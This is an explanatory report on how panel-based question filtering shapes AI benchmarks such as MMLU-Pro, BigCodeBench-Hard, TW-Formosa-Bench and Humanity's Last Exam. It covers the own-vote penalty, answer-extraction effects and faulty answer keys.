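Besides filtering the questions, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write extra wrong answers to bring most questions from four options to ten, which lowered the guessing rate from 25% to about 11%. They also added more than 5,000 questions, mostly from a website with worked problems in science and engineering. Experts checked the questions and answers and found 350 wrong answers and 385 unusable questions among those from MMLU, as well as 1,953 supposedly wrong options that were correct. This review was important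 because the filter would have raised the share of such errors.

The share of questions that the panel removed ranged from 16% in mathematics to 57% in history and 60% in business. This fits Bowman and Dahl's warning about skills that the filter models already have. The new questions changed the balance of subjects even more than the filter did, as the table shows.

| Subjects | Share of MMLU | Share after the filter | Share of MMLU-Pro |
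|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, physics, chemistry and engineering | 15% | 21% | 39% |
| History, law, philosophy and psychology | 42% | 41% | 23% |

The effect of chain-of-thought prompting suggests that these changes altered what the benchmark measures. In this kind of prompting, the tester asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The next table compares scores with and without it.

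| Model | MMLU, direct answer | MMLU, chain of thought | MMLU-Pro, direct answer | MMLU-Pro, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.2% | 88.7% | 53.5% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 86.7% | 86.5% | 48.4% | 63.7% |
| Phi-3-medium | 78.0% | 79.4% | 47.5% | 55.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.6% | 62.7% | 31.5% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 66.0% | 62.4% | 27.0% | 33.7% |

Chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4o's score by 1.5 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on MMLU-Pro. It lowered the two smallest models' scores by nearly 4 points on MMLU but raised them by 4 to 7 points on MMLU-Pro. When the models answered directly, GPT-4-Turbo led Phi-3-medium by 8.7 points on MMLU but only 0.9 points on MMLU-Pro. With chain-of-thought prompting, the MMLU-Pro lead grew to 8.0 points, so most of the gap between these two models there comes from how much more GPT-4-Turbo gains from writing out its reasoning.

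Wang and colleagues take the larger gains as evidence that MMLU-Pro tests deeper reasoning, but the gains may be larger because it has more calculation. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin et al., 2024) found that chain-of-thought prompting helped only on the mathematical parts of MMLU and MMLU-Pro. As much as 95% of the gain on MMLU came from questions with an equals sign in their text or in the model's output. Nobody has measured how much of the larger gain on MMLU-Pro is due to the panel's filter rather than the new questions or the extra options.

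Knowledge still matters on MMLU-Pro. Experts examined 120 of GPT-4o's mistakes and attributed 39% to faulty reasoning, 35% to missing specialist knowledge and 12% to calculation errors.

MMLU-Pro separated models better than MMLU did. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4o led GPT-4-Turbo by 2.2 points on MMLU and 8.9 points on MMLU-Pro. By the simple standard error formula, the gap grew from about 6 standard errors to about 15. Scores also depended less on prompt wording. Across 24 reasonable prompts, they typically varied by 4 to 5 points on MMLU and by about 2 points on MMLU-Pro. But most of the added room for higher scores has since disappeared. Gemma 4 31B scores 85.2% on MMLU-Pro, close to where MMLU scores had stalled in 2024.

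### Why a model's own vote cannot help it

Suppose a panel of models A, B, C and D keeps an item if fewer than half of them pass it, so at most one may pass. If none of B, C and D pass, the panel keeps the item whatever A does. If two or more of them pass, the panel removes it. A's result therefore matters only when exactly one of the others passes, and the panel then keeps the item if A fails it and removes it if A passes. The same is true of each other member.

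The effect can be large even when the filter is no harsher than it would be without A. Suppose there are 100 items, with these results:

| How many of B, C and D pass | Items | Items A passes | Kept with A on the panel | Kept with E in A's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 8 | 40 | 40 |
| Exactly one | 20 | 10 | 10 (A passes none) | 10 (A passes 5) |
| Two or three | 40 | 36 | 0 | 0 |

With A on the panel, 50 items remain and A passes 8 of them, or 16%. Now an outside model, E, replaces A. E also passes 10 of the 20 undecided items, but only 5 of these are among the 10 that A passes. Fifty items remain again, but A passes 13 of them, or 26%, which is 10 points higher than when its own vote helped select the items.

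The loss in this example is the own-vote penalty. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proved that it can never be negative, whatever the threshold, the other panel members or the pool of items. Let n be the number of items kept with the member on the panel, and let s be its score on the items kept when an outside model takes its place. Let e be the number of items kept only with the member's vote, and l the number kept only with the outside model's vote. If both panels keep at least one item, then

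own-vote penalty = [e × s + l × (1 − s)] / n

None of these terms can be negative. In the example, e and l are both 5, s is 0.26 and n is 50, so the penalty is (1.3 + 3.7)/50, or 10 points.

The proof applies only when the same answers are used to choose the items and to compute the score. If a tester runs the model again, the model may pass some items that it failed the first time by bad luck. The penalty would then usually be smaller, just as BeTaL's best settings usually looked less accurate on new items.

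### How large the penalty is

Li estimated the penalty from stored results for individual items on BigCodeBench and MMLU. For each panel size, Li drew 100 random panels and applied the rule of BigCodeBench-Hard or MMLU-Pro. Li isolated the effect of a member's own vote by comparing two of that member's scores, one with an outside model in its place on the panel and one with the same outside model in another member's place.

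BigCodeBench presents each task in two formats, a detailed description called Complete and a shorter instruction called Instruct. The table gives the average penalty in percentage points, using the Complete format for BigCodeBench. The ranges follow from Li's finding that the penalty multiplied by the panel size stayed between 32.3 and 37.7 in that format. The penalty was smaller in the Instruct format, where the product stayed between 24.6 and 28.4.

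| Models on the panel | BigCodeBench (Complete) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.1–9.4 | 9.8 |
| 8 | 4.07 | 6.48 |
| 32 | 1.0–1.2 | 2.1 |
| 64 | 0.5–0.6 | 1.03 |
| 96 | 0.39 | not tested |

Being on a panel of eight, the size MMLU-Pro used, lowered a model's score by about 3 to 6.5 points on average, depending on the benchmark and prompt format. That is enough to change a model's place in many rankings. Adding items would not remove the penalty, since it is a bias rather than sampling error, but adding panel members would reduce it. Doubling the panel size roughly halved the penalty on BigCodeBench and reduced it by less on MMLU.

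Models from the same family can also fail the same questions. When Li replaced a panel member along with its relatives on the panel, the MMLU penalty was about 10 points for panels of four models and 1.7 points for panels of 64. The relatives' share of the penalty did not shrink steadily as panels grew, because larger random panels included more models from the same family.

Part of the penalty carries over to answers that weren't used in the selection. Li selected tasks by the votes of eight-model panels, based on their answers to BigCodeBench's Complete prompts, and then scored the panel members on both formats. They lost 4.05 points on the Complete answers and 1.24 points on the Instruct answers. For panels of 4 to 64 models, the penalty on the other format was about a third of the original. Retesting panel members with a different prompt would therefore reduce the bias but not remove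 it. Both formats use the same tasks, so this doesn't test the models on new tasks.

Models outside the panel can lose points if models from the same family are on it. For each of seven families, Li compared panels of eight that had four members from that family with panels of eight that had only one. With four, the family's other models scored 0.66 points lower (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 0.80), relative to similar models from families whose number of panel members did not change. Li detected a drop of 0.33 to just under 1 point in six of the seven families, but detected none for Mistral's models.

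This is much milder than the drop of several places in Phang and colleagues' experiment. They filtered with one model at a time, and the models that lost rank shared the filter's base model. A panel reduces each model's influence, and members of the same family don't always share a base. When scores are close together, a small difference in points can also produce a large difference in rank.

### Whether the ranking changed

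Li also looked for these effects in the released version of MMLU-Pro. The panel's original votes are not public, so Li matched questions by their text and found that 6,580 of MMLU's 14,042 test questions had survived into MMLU-Pro. Stored MMLU results existed for five of the eight filter models. Compared with similar models that were not on the panel, these five did 1.68 points worse on the surviving questions than their results on all questions would suggest.

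Of the five, Llama-2-13B lost 5.4 points, Llama-2-7B lost 2.0, and Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B lost about 1 point each, while Yi-6B did 1.1 points better than expected. This doesn't contradict the proof, because these stored answers are not the ones used in the vote.

On MMLU-Pro's own questions, most of which have ten options, the estimated loss was a similar 1.57 points for the six filter models with results. Being on the panel is less clearly the cause here, because 14% of the equally large groups that Li picked from models not on the panel showed a loss at least as large.

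To see whether the filter changed the ranking, Li compared every pair among the five filter models and 70 models not derived from them. In 261 of 2,775 pairs, the model that scored higher on the full MMLU scored lower on the questions that survived the filter. In random sets with the same number of questions per subject, this happened in 16 to 39 pairs. However, none of the 261 changes was statistically significant on its own after Li corrected for the number of comparisons.

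Most of the changes involved models near the guessing rate. Li used the original four-option questions, so a model that guesses scores 25%. Of the 70 models not derived from the filter models, 31 had scored below 40% on all questions, and these scored between 24.2% and 27.3% on the surviving ones. The filter had caused a floor effect, and the order of these models was now mostly noise. Among the 35 models that scored at least 30% on the surviving questions, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, compared with 1 to 8 for random sets. Li chose the 30% limit after seeing the results, so this finding is less secure, but it fits the narrow range of scores and unstable ranks on MNLI and SNLI. The floor effect may also be weaker in the published MMLU-Pro, where the additional options lower the guessing rate.

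Harder questions alone could account for some of the changes. To check this, Li drew more random sets that matched the surviving questions in subject, estimated difficulty and correct answer letter. Among the models not derived from the filter models, the surviving questions still produced 113 changes in 1,191 pairs, compared with 46 to 63 for the matched sets. When Li excluded models scoring near the guessing rate, the surviving questions produced 3 changes in 241 pairs, compared with 1 to 5 for the matched sets.

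The clearest changes involved descendants of Llama 2, which accounted for four of the eight votes. When Li added 79 models derived from the filter models, 36 pairs changed order by a statistically reliable amount. In all 36, the model that fell behind was a descendant of Llama-2-7B or Llama-2-13B. Descendants of Llama-2-7B changed order with models not derived from the filter models in 315 of 770 pairs, compared with 34 to 44 for the matched sets.

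One would expect this pattern if the panel's composition put the Llama 2 line at a disadvantage, but the pattern doesn't prove that it did. MMLU-Pro's experts removed more questions after the filter, and the released data don't show which questions each stage removed. The matched sets were also up to about 2 points easier than the surviving questions for the stronger models.

Li found that BigCodeBench-Hard's filter did not detectably reorder models more than a random selection of tasks would. Of 11,628 pairs of models, 935 changed order between the full benchmark and the 148 hard tasks, compared with 615 to 975 for random sets of 148 tasks. With so few tasks, though, real changes could easily go undetected. At a score of 28%, the standard error is about 3.7 points, so even two models 7 points apart would be hard to rank with confidence.

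Li describes the panel studies as exploratory. They used one stored run per model and prompt format, and identified model families by name. They also drew panels at random, whereas benchmark makers choose theirs. A chosen panel could be more or less varied than a typical random one, so its penalty could differ from the averages in the table.

To reduce the problem, Li recommends that benchmark makers publish the panel's members, the exact rule and the results on each item. Li also recommends that comparisons list panel members and their relatives separately from other models. Makers can also choose items with one group of models and rank only a different group. This removes the own-vote penalty, although relatives of the panel's members may remain at a disadvantage. Spreading the panel across more families reduced that disadvantage on BigCodeBench, but Li did not test whether it makes the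 ranking more accurate.

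## TW-Formosa-Bench: a score band that held for six weeks

TW-Formosa-Bench, a test of everyday knowledge about Taiwan, uses the mildest kind of panel filter, which drops a question only if every model on the panel answers it correctly. In August 2026, its seven panel members scored between 46.9% and 74.6% on the remaining questions. By mid-October, 79 of the 108 models on its public leaderboard scored outside that band. The makers' detailed results show how many points most of the panel members lost because their own answers helped decide which questions were dropped.

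### Questions about everyday Taiwan

*OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced two sets of four-option questions. TW-Exam-Bench has 255,854 questions from 15 years of Taiwan's national examinations, in 148 subjects. TW-Formosa-Bench covers topics that never appear in these examinations, such as the designer of the Weiwuying arts centre or the metro's rules on drinking water.

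The facts in TW-Formosa-Bench come from Taiwan.md's *開源台灣知識庫* (Open-Source Taiwan Knowledge Base), a community-edited website. The researchers split 924 articles into 2,972 passages and had OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b write a question about each. A second model checked that the passage supported the marked answer and that no other option was right. It rejected 256 questions, and 2,665 remained after further checks. The researchers also shuffled the options because gpt-oss-120b had put the right answer in option A 84% of the time.

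Huang and colleagues say that no model wrote a "ground truth", meaning that every correct answer had to come from the articles. This guarantee is limited because AI helped draft some of the articles, which the community continues to review, according to a notice on Taiwan.md. The check against the passage would not catch a mistake in the passage itself.

An earlier version of the filter kept only questions that couldn't be answered without the source. It favoured details such as registration fees and edition numbers, which someone who knows Taiwan well would have no reason to remember. The researchers discarded it because such questions tested memory of the website rather than knowledge of Taiwan. When they explicitly told the question writer not to depend on the source, the share of questions that didn't depend on it fell from 40% to 32%.

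The final filter may have a milder version of the same fault. Questions that all seven panel members answer correctly probably cover some of the best-known facts about Taiwan, so removing them makes the test less about everyday knowledge.

### How the filter produced the band

The panel consisted of seven open-weight models. A public record lists their names, the rule and the date, 24 August 2026. The researchers kept the 1,696 questions that at least one model got wrong and removed the 969 that all seven got right. The panel's median score on the remaining questions was about 54%.

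The paper calls 46.9–74.6% the band the selection targeted, but its limits are the lowest and highest scores on the panel, so all seven models were inside it by definition.

Every panel member lost exactly 969 right answers when the researchers removed those questions. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, went from 1,765 right out of 2,665 (66.2%) to 796 out of 1,696 (46.9%). Because the loss was equal, the filter could not change the panel's ranking, but it widened the gaps between scores. Mistral-Large-675B's lead over Llama-3.3-70B grew from 17.7 points to 27.7.

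The wider gap is no more reliable than the old one. A paired test counts only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Those questions are the same as before, so the test gives the same result. For comparing panel members, the filter's only benefit is 36% fewer questions to run.

Huang and colleagues also report that deleting questions every model solves lowered top scores by only 0.6 to 3.0 points. They conclude that benchmark makers have to write harder questions or select harder subsets. Yet the rule for TW-Formosa-Bench only deletes questions that all seven models solved, and it lowered the panel's scores by 9 to 19 points.

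The effect depends on how many questions every model answers correctly. If a model scores s and the makers delete a share d of the questions, all of which it solved, its score falls by d(1 − s)/(1 − d). A model at 90% loses 1.1 points if they delete 10% of the questions and 5.6 points if they delete 36%. The effect is therefore small when there are few such questions or when the model already scores close to 100%.

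### Selecting questions without one model's vote

Questions that a panel fails might be harder for that panel than for other models. To check this, Huang and colleagues ran a leave-one-out test, in which they selected questions using the votes of six panel members and then scored the seventh on those questions. The table shows the results for six of the seven models.

| Model left out | Its score on all 2,665 questions | Its score on the selection | Average of the six voters on the selection | Gap in points |
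|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large-675B | 83.9% | 75.4% | 54.7% | +20.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 73.9% | 61.3% | 56.2% | +5.1 |
| Nemotron-Super-120B | 70.9% | 56.1% | 57.2% | −1.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 70.1% | 56.3% | 56.3% | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 69.3% | 54.2% | 57.1% | −2.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.2% | 52.9% | 54.7% | −1.8 |

Four of the models scored within 3 points of the voters' average. The researchers take this as evidence that the selection has almost no bias for mid-strength models. They also say the ranking stayed the same everywhere, but Gemma 3 27B and Nemotron swapped places. The swap means little, since the two were 0.2 points apart on slightly different sets of questions.

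Qwen3.8-27B, which was not used in the selection, scored 72.0% on all the questions and 59.0% on the published ones. The second score is about one point above the panel's average of 57.9%, so the band also fit at least one outside model of similar strength.

Gemma 4 31B also scored 59.0% on the published questions, but it had led Qwen by 1.9 points, or about 51 questions, on the full set. The filter removed 969 questions, all of which Gemma had solved by definition and about 51 of which Qwen had failed. Huang and colleagues treat the tie as a sign that the ranking survived, but the filter had removed Gemma's whole lead.

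### What each model's own vote cost

Gemma's lost lead is a case of the own-vote penalty, which can be calculated from the published figures. Llama-3.3-70B correctly answered 52.9% of the 1,505 questions chosen without its vote, or about 796. Its vote adds the 191 questions that it alone failed, so its published score is about 796 right answers out of 1,696, or 46.9%, a loss of 6.0 points.

| Model | Questions chosen without its vote | Questions it alone failed | Score without its vote | Published score | Own-vote penalty in points |
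|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large-675B | 1,679 | 17 | 75.4% | 74.6% | 0.8 |
| Nemotron-Super-120B | 1,643 | 53 | 56.1% | 54.3% | 1.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1,633 | 63 | 61.3% | 59.0% | 2.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1,622 | 74 | 54.2% | 51.8% | 2.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1,599 | 97 | 56.3% | 53.1% | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,505 | 191 | 52.9% | 46.9% | 6.0 |

Li's proof assumed that an outside model replaces the member. Here no model does, so the vote can only add questions that the member failed.

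For 495 questions, one of the six models was the only panel member that failed. At least 29% of the benchmark was therefore included because of a single model's mistake, and some of those mistakes might not recur in a second run.

These penalties are consistent with the small gaps in the leave-one-out test, because each gap combines two effects that can cancel out. On the full set, Llama-3.3-70B had about 218 fewer right answers than the average of the other six models, which would put it 14.5 points behind them over 1,505 questions. But those six models, as the voters, had removed the 1,160 questions they all solved, and Llama had failed 191 of these. The removal therefore took 191 fewer right answers from Llama than from each voter, which narrowed the gap by 12.7 points to −1.8. For Gemma 3 27B, both effects come to about 97 questions, so its gap is zero.

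The test supports the claim that a new model of middling strength will score near the panel's average, but it doesn't show that panel members and other models can be compared fairly. Huang and colleagues point out, for instance, that gemma-3-4B-T1-it, a small model tuned for Taiwan, scored 46.2%, within a point of the far larger Llama-3.3-70B. The scores are this close partly because of the 191 questions that Llama was bound to get wrong. If the small model got half of those right, it would trail Llama by about 7 points on the other 1,505.

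The leaderboard carries a warning that gpt-oss-120b may have an advantage because it wrote the questions. However, its own vote puts it at a disadvantage of 2.4 points.

### The leaderboard in October

On 14 October, just over seven weeks after the researchers fixed the selection, the leaderboard had 108 models, with 29 inside the band, 22 above it and 57 below. The best, one of Google's Gemini models, scored 91.6%. Huang and colleagues write that the band had come to describe the middle of the field, but the median score, 45.4%, was slightly below it.

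The band held for about six weeks, but this probably doesn't measure how fast models improved. The panel had no closed models from the leading companies, and it included Llama-3.1-405B, which dates from 2024. Some of the models on the leaderboard came out after August, but stronger models than the panel's best were almost certainly available when the panel voted, so the best models' scores may never have fallen within the band.

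Huang and colleagues distinguish two lifetimes of a tuned benchmark. The calibration lifetime is how long its stated score band remains true, which here was about six weeks. The discriminative lifetime is how long the benchmark can still separate models. They expect this to be much longer, because the October scores spanned 91 points. Differences in answer format inflate that spread, but scores still spanned 66 points among the models that reliably used the required format.

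A benchmark can therefore stay useful after scores move outside its stated band, but the band should always be given with a date. After only seven weeks, it is less certain how long TW-Formosa-Bench will separate models, especially the strongest ones. Eight models scored above 85%, and the best can gain at most another 8.4 points. Akhtar and colleagues advise designers to ensure that gaps between models exceed the uncertainty in the scores. With 1,696 questions, the simple standard error formula requires a gap of about 2 points between two models near 90%, so the remaining 8.4 points leave some room to distinguish better models.

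The researchers published each question's difficulty so others can select a new subset for newer models. The strongest models leave few hard questions to select from, and the leader fails only about 142 of the published questions. If it also solves nearly all the deleted ones, a subset on which it scores 54% could have only about 310 questions. Its score would then have a standard error of 2.8 points, and any questions with a wrong answer key would make up a larger share of the subset.

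### How answer extraction can move a score

Before a program can mark an answer, it has to find the answer in the model's output. This step, called answer extraction, can change a score by more than any filter on the questions. Huang and colleagues tried two methods with the same model on the same civics exam questions. In the first, they gave the model only the question and had a program search its free-form reply for an option letter. The model scored 20.8%, which is below chance. In one case the program extracted the letter W, which wasn't an option. In the second, they told the model to put its final letter in a marked box and counted any reply without a readable box as wrong. The model scored 93.9%.

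The instructions changed along with the extraction method, which changed the model's replies too, so extraction alone may not explain the whole 73-point difference. But extraction can have an effect that large by itself. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a study of cybersecurity tests, found that published extraction rules gave scores up to 79.7 points apart on identical model outputs.

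On TW-Formosa-Bench, whether one model falls inside the band depends only on how its answers are extracted. The Taiwanese model Llama-3.1-TAIDE-LX-8B boxed its answer for only 67.0% of the questions. Under the strict rule, which accepts only boxed answers, it scores 38.8%, below the band. When a program also looks for letters elsewhere in the same replies, the model scores 55.4%, close to the panel's median. A benchmark's makers could likewise hit or miss a target score by changing only the extraction rule.

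The leaderboard itself had this problem until 14 October. It used the boxed answer if there was one and otherwise searched the rest of the reply, so models that ignored the instructions got more lenient marking than models that followed them. When the researchers switched to the strict rule, 185 of the 215 scores on their two benchmarks changed, 49 of them by more than ten points. They now publish the lenient score beside the strict one.

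The format may also have affected which questions are in the benchmark. The panel voted under the strict rule, so a right answer outside the box counted as a failure and was enough to keep a question. On the examination benchmark, Llama-3.3-70B boxed its answer 94.0% of the time and Nemotron 89.2%. If they did the same here, some questions are in TW-Formosa-Bench because of a formatting failure.

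A small fault in a prompt can do similar damage. An early version of the instructions used the Chinese character 甲, which marks the first item in a list, as a placeholder for the answer. Mistral-Large-675B copied this style and answered with Chinese characters instead of A to D, so it scored 58.2%, the lowest of the models tested. After the researchers rewrote the prompt, it scored 83.9%, the highest. Qwen3.8-27B lost only 17 of 60,389 answers to the same fault. If the panel had voted with the faulty prompt, every question that Mistral answered in Chinese characters would have stayed in the benchmark, however easy it was.

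OpenTWBench's Hugging Face page advises users to check the parse rate, the share of replies in which the program finds an answer, before they believe a low score. That check would miss some errors. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard et al., 2026) compared pattern-based marking with the verdicts of a language model that agreed with human markers 97.5% of the time. On multiple-choice tests, pattern-based marking lowered Qwen-3 32B's score by 23.8 points and dropped it about 18 places among 36 models, while Gemma-3 27B's score hardly changed. Only 0.5 of those points came from replies in which the program found no answer. The rest came from replies in which it found one but failed to match it with the right option.

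Some testers avoid extraction by comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to each option, but this can also change the result. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) measured what share of 12 models' correct answers stayed correct when the test's set-up changed. On average, 60% stayed correct under every change in option order, 40% under every change in prompt format, and 31% under every change in scoring method, including the switch from written answers to probabilities.

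The scoring rule can also change what a benchmark seems to measure. TW-Formosa-Bench ranks models in almost the same order as the examination benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.97 across 107 models, where 1 would mean identical order. The main exception is a group of seven models tuned for Taiwan, which do better on everyday knowledge. Under the strict rule, they rank an average of 6.9 places higher on TW-Formosa-Bench than on the examinations, though a single model accounts for much of that gain. Under the lenient rule, the average gain is 15.6 places.

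## Humanity's Last Exam: aiming for a score near zero

MMLU-Pro and BigCodeBench-Hard kept questions that about half of a panel could answer. Humanity's Last Exam accepted most questions only if every model tested got them wrong, so it aimed for a score close to zero. Most models scored below 10% at launch. Much of that difficulty was real, but choosing questions that models get wrong also lets in questions whose answer key is wrong. Experts who checked parts of the exam disputed between 15% and 30% of the answers.

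### How the filter worked

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, collected questions from nearly 1,000 experts in 50 countries. They offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the exam's contributors (2026) describe the filter in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Contributors had to test each question on several models before submitting it. All the models had to fail an exact-answer question. One model could get a multiple-choice question right, because with five or more options that might be a lucky guess. Every question went to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and text-only questions also went to o1-mini and o1-preview.

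Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions stumped the models. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped refine these and narrow them to about 6,000 candidates, from which the organizers chose a public set and a private one. The first version of the preprint *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) had 3,000 public questions. The organizers later removed some that were faulty or easy to look up, and the public set now has 2,500.

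Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam. Biology and medicine account for 11%, computer science and AI for 10%, chemistry for 7% and engineering for 4%. Physics, the humanities and social sciences, and a mixed group of other subjects each account for 9%. A model that scored 60% in mathematics and 20% in everything else would average about 36%, so a high score may mostly reflect mathematical skill.

The questions are also hard in different ways. The mathematics questions are meant to require deep reasoning, while others depend on very specialized knowledge. One asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. The filter doesn't distinguish between the two kinds, because models answer both incorrectly.

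### Why models in the filter scored above zero

The table shows early scores on the finished exam. The o3-mini figure comes from the latest version of *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), and the others come from the 2026 paper.

| Model | Used in the filter? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |
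| DeepSeek-R1 (text-only questions) | No | 8.5% |
| o3-mini | No | 13.4% |

The first four models had failed nearly all of these questions once. They still got some right because a model's answers vary from run to run. Suppose that each of six models has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly, independently of the others. There is a 53% chance that all six will fail it and the question will enter the exam. When the makers run the models again, each still has a 10% chance of getting it right.

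Multiple-choice questions leave even more room for luck. If six models guess at random among five options, there is a 66% chance that at most one is right and the question passes the filter. These questions make up 24% of the exam, so a model that guessed on all of them and got everything else wrong would score up to 4.8%, more than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro scored. Models can do worse than random guessing if the wrong options are tempting, and the filter tends to keep such questions.

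The makers could have removed more questions by running the models repeatedly, but chose to leave this noise in. They warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. The models' ranking is also doubtful, because the filter removed questions that o1 answered correctly, a penalty that DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini don't have.

Scores rose quickly after launch. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 21.6% and GPT-5 25.3%. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a paper on a different reasoning benchmark, reports that the best model on the exam's public leaderboard scored about 38% by February 2026. Around March, the Neuroscience News article *Humanity's Last Exam* reported that even the most advanced models, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, struggled to exceed 50%. Developers have released stronger models since, so the best scores of late 2026 are probably higher.

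### How a filter for failure collects faulty questions

This filter, like the one behind MMLU-Pro, raised the share of questions with a wrong answer key. The size of the increase depends on how many correctly keyed questions the models fail.

Suppose that contributors submit 1,000 questions and 3% have a wrong key. The models fail all 30 of these, but only 10% of the 970 sound questions, which is 97. The filter keeps 127 questions, of which 30, or 24%, are faulty. In general, if w is the share of faulty questions among the candidates and f is the share of sound questions that the models fail, then

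faulty share after the filter = w / [w + (1 − w)f]

The table keeps w at 3% and varies f.

| Sound questions that the models fail | Questions kept out of 1,000 | Faulty share of those kept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 515 | 6% |
| 20% | 224 | 13% |
| 10% | 127 | 24% |
| 5% | 79 | 38% |
| 1% | 40 | 76% |

A maker who uses stronger models to select harder questions will therefore also get a larger share of faulty ones, unless contributors make fewer mistakes or reviewers catch more of them. The formula ignores the faulty questions that the filter removes because a model matches the wrong answer key, which sometimes happens when the model guesses or makes the same mistake as the contributor.

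For Humanity's Last Exam, the models failed 13,000 of 70,000 attempted questions, or about 19%. If 3% of the attempted questions had a wrong answer key and the models failed all of those, 2,100 of the 13,000 would have been faulty, or 16%. This estimate is rough because contributors could revise a question and resubmit it, so some attempts were versions of the same question.

Reviewers could not easily correct this. Many questions were so specialized that the makers did not expect reviewers to verify the whole solution, and according to Phan and colleagues, reviewers could skip a full check if it would take more than five minutes. The prizes may have made the problem worse, because contributors needed questions that models failed, and a question with a subtle mistake in its answer key met that requirement.

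Another clean-up step may have slightly raised the share of faulty questions. The makers picked out questions that a model answered correctly with a search tool but not without one, then removed those whose answers were easy to find. This step would rarely have removed a question with a wrong answer key, because the search would have had to turn up the same wrong answer.

### The audit of chemistry and biology

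In July 2025, FutureHouse, an organization that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. It used its own literature agent and independent experts (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). Peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of checked questions (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*).

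The exam's makers replied with lower figures. They had hired students from leading American universities to solve an apparently random sample of 200 questions in full. Whenever a student flagged an error, the organizers, the student and the question's author discussed it until they agreed. The makers then removed or revised questions with similar problems and repeated the process with 200 new questions. They estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public set. With a sample of 200, that estimate could easily be 5 percentage points too high or too low.

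A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions found a disagreement rate of about 18%. When the benchmark's makers counted every question that at least one reviewer objected to, the rate rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many experts must reject an answer before it counts as wrong.

The makers have a reasonable case for using several reviewers. Sometimes one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the question, and the others had missed it. They also say that some answers come from contributors' own experiments, so they may not appear in published research, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option.

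These defences have limits. Authors can correct a reviewer's misunderstanding, but they also have a reason to defend their own questions. And if an answer rests on one person's unpublished experiment, outsiders can't easily check it. Even the lowest estimate matters for a benchmark whose scores began below 10%. If 15.4% of the answer keys are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 85%.

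### A corrected version of the exam

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. They work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. Outside experts first judged each problem, answer and solution. Several leading models then made eight attempts at each question, to help identify questions where the models strongly disagreed with the answer key. Alibaba's own experts made the final decision and accepted 668 questions without changes.

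Two independent teams of experts proposed corrections to questions that looked faulty but repairable, keeping each question's original purpose. Alibaba's experts then chose or combined the proposals, producing 1,143 revised questions. Another 689 remain uncertain because experts disagreed, the question needed unusual assumptions, or nobody available had the right expertise.

Only 27% of the exam passed unchanged. The share of wrong answers may be lower than the remaining 73%, because uncertain questions may be sound and some revisions may concern the written solution, which doesn't affect a model's score.

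Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the corrected version. On questions whose original problem statement or answer was wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points. If the whole average gain came from fixing these errors, dividing it by the gain on the flawed questions suggests that roughly a quarter of the questions were flawed. The estimate is rough, partly because leaving out uncertain questions could also raise the average.

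Using models in the check also introduces a bias. A question is easier to certify when several models reach the official answer, so certified questions may be easier for models than equally sound questions that no model can solve. Part of the gain could come from this selection rather than from better answer keys.

The exam's makers plan HLE-Rolling, a regularly updated version with corrections and new questions. They intend researchers to move to it once models reach the original's "noise ceiling", where the remaining failures mostly reflect faults in the exam.

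### Broken tasks in SWE-bench

Faults can be common among the tasks that models fail, even when people have reviewed them. SWE-bench Verified is a coding benchmark of 500 human-reviewed tasks based on real software problems. A program marks each solution by running tests that the model hasn't seen. According to Useful Machines, a website that summarized OpenAI's findings, OpenAI examined 138 of the tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4%). Most of the tasks in a harder benchmark made from those 138 would therefore have been faulty.

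In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after an audit described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

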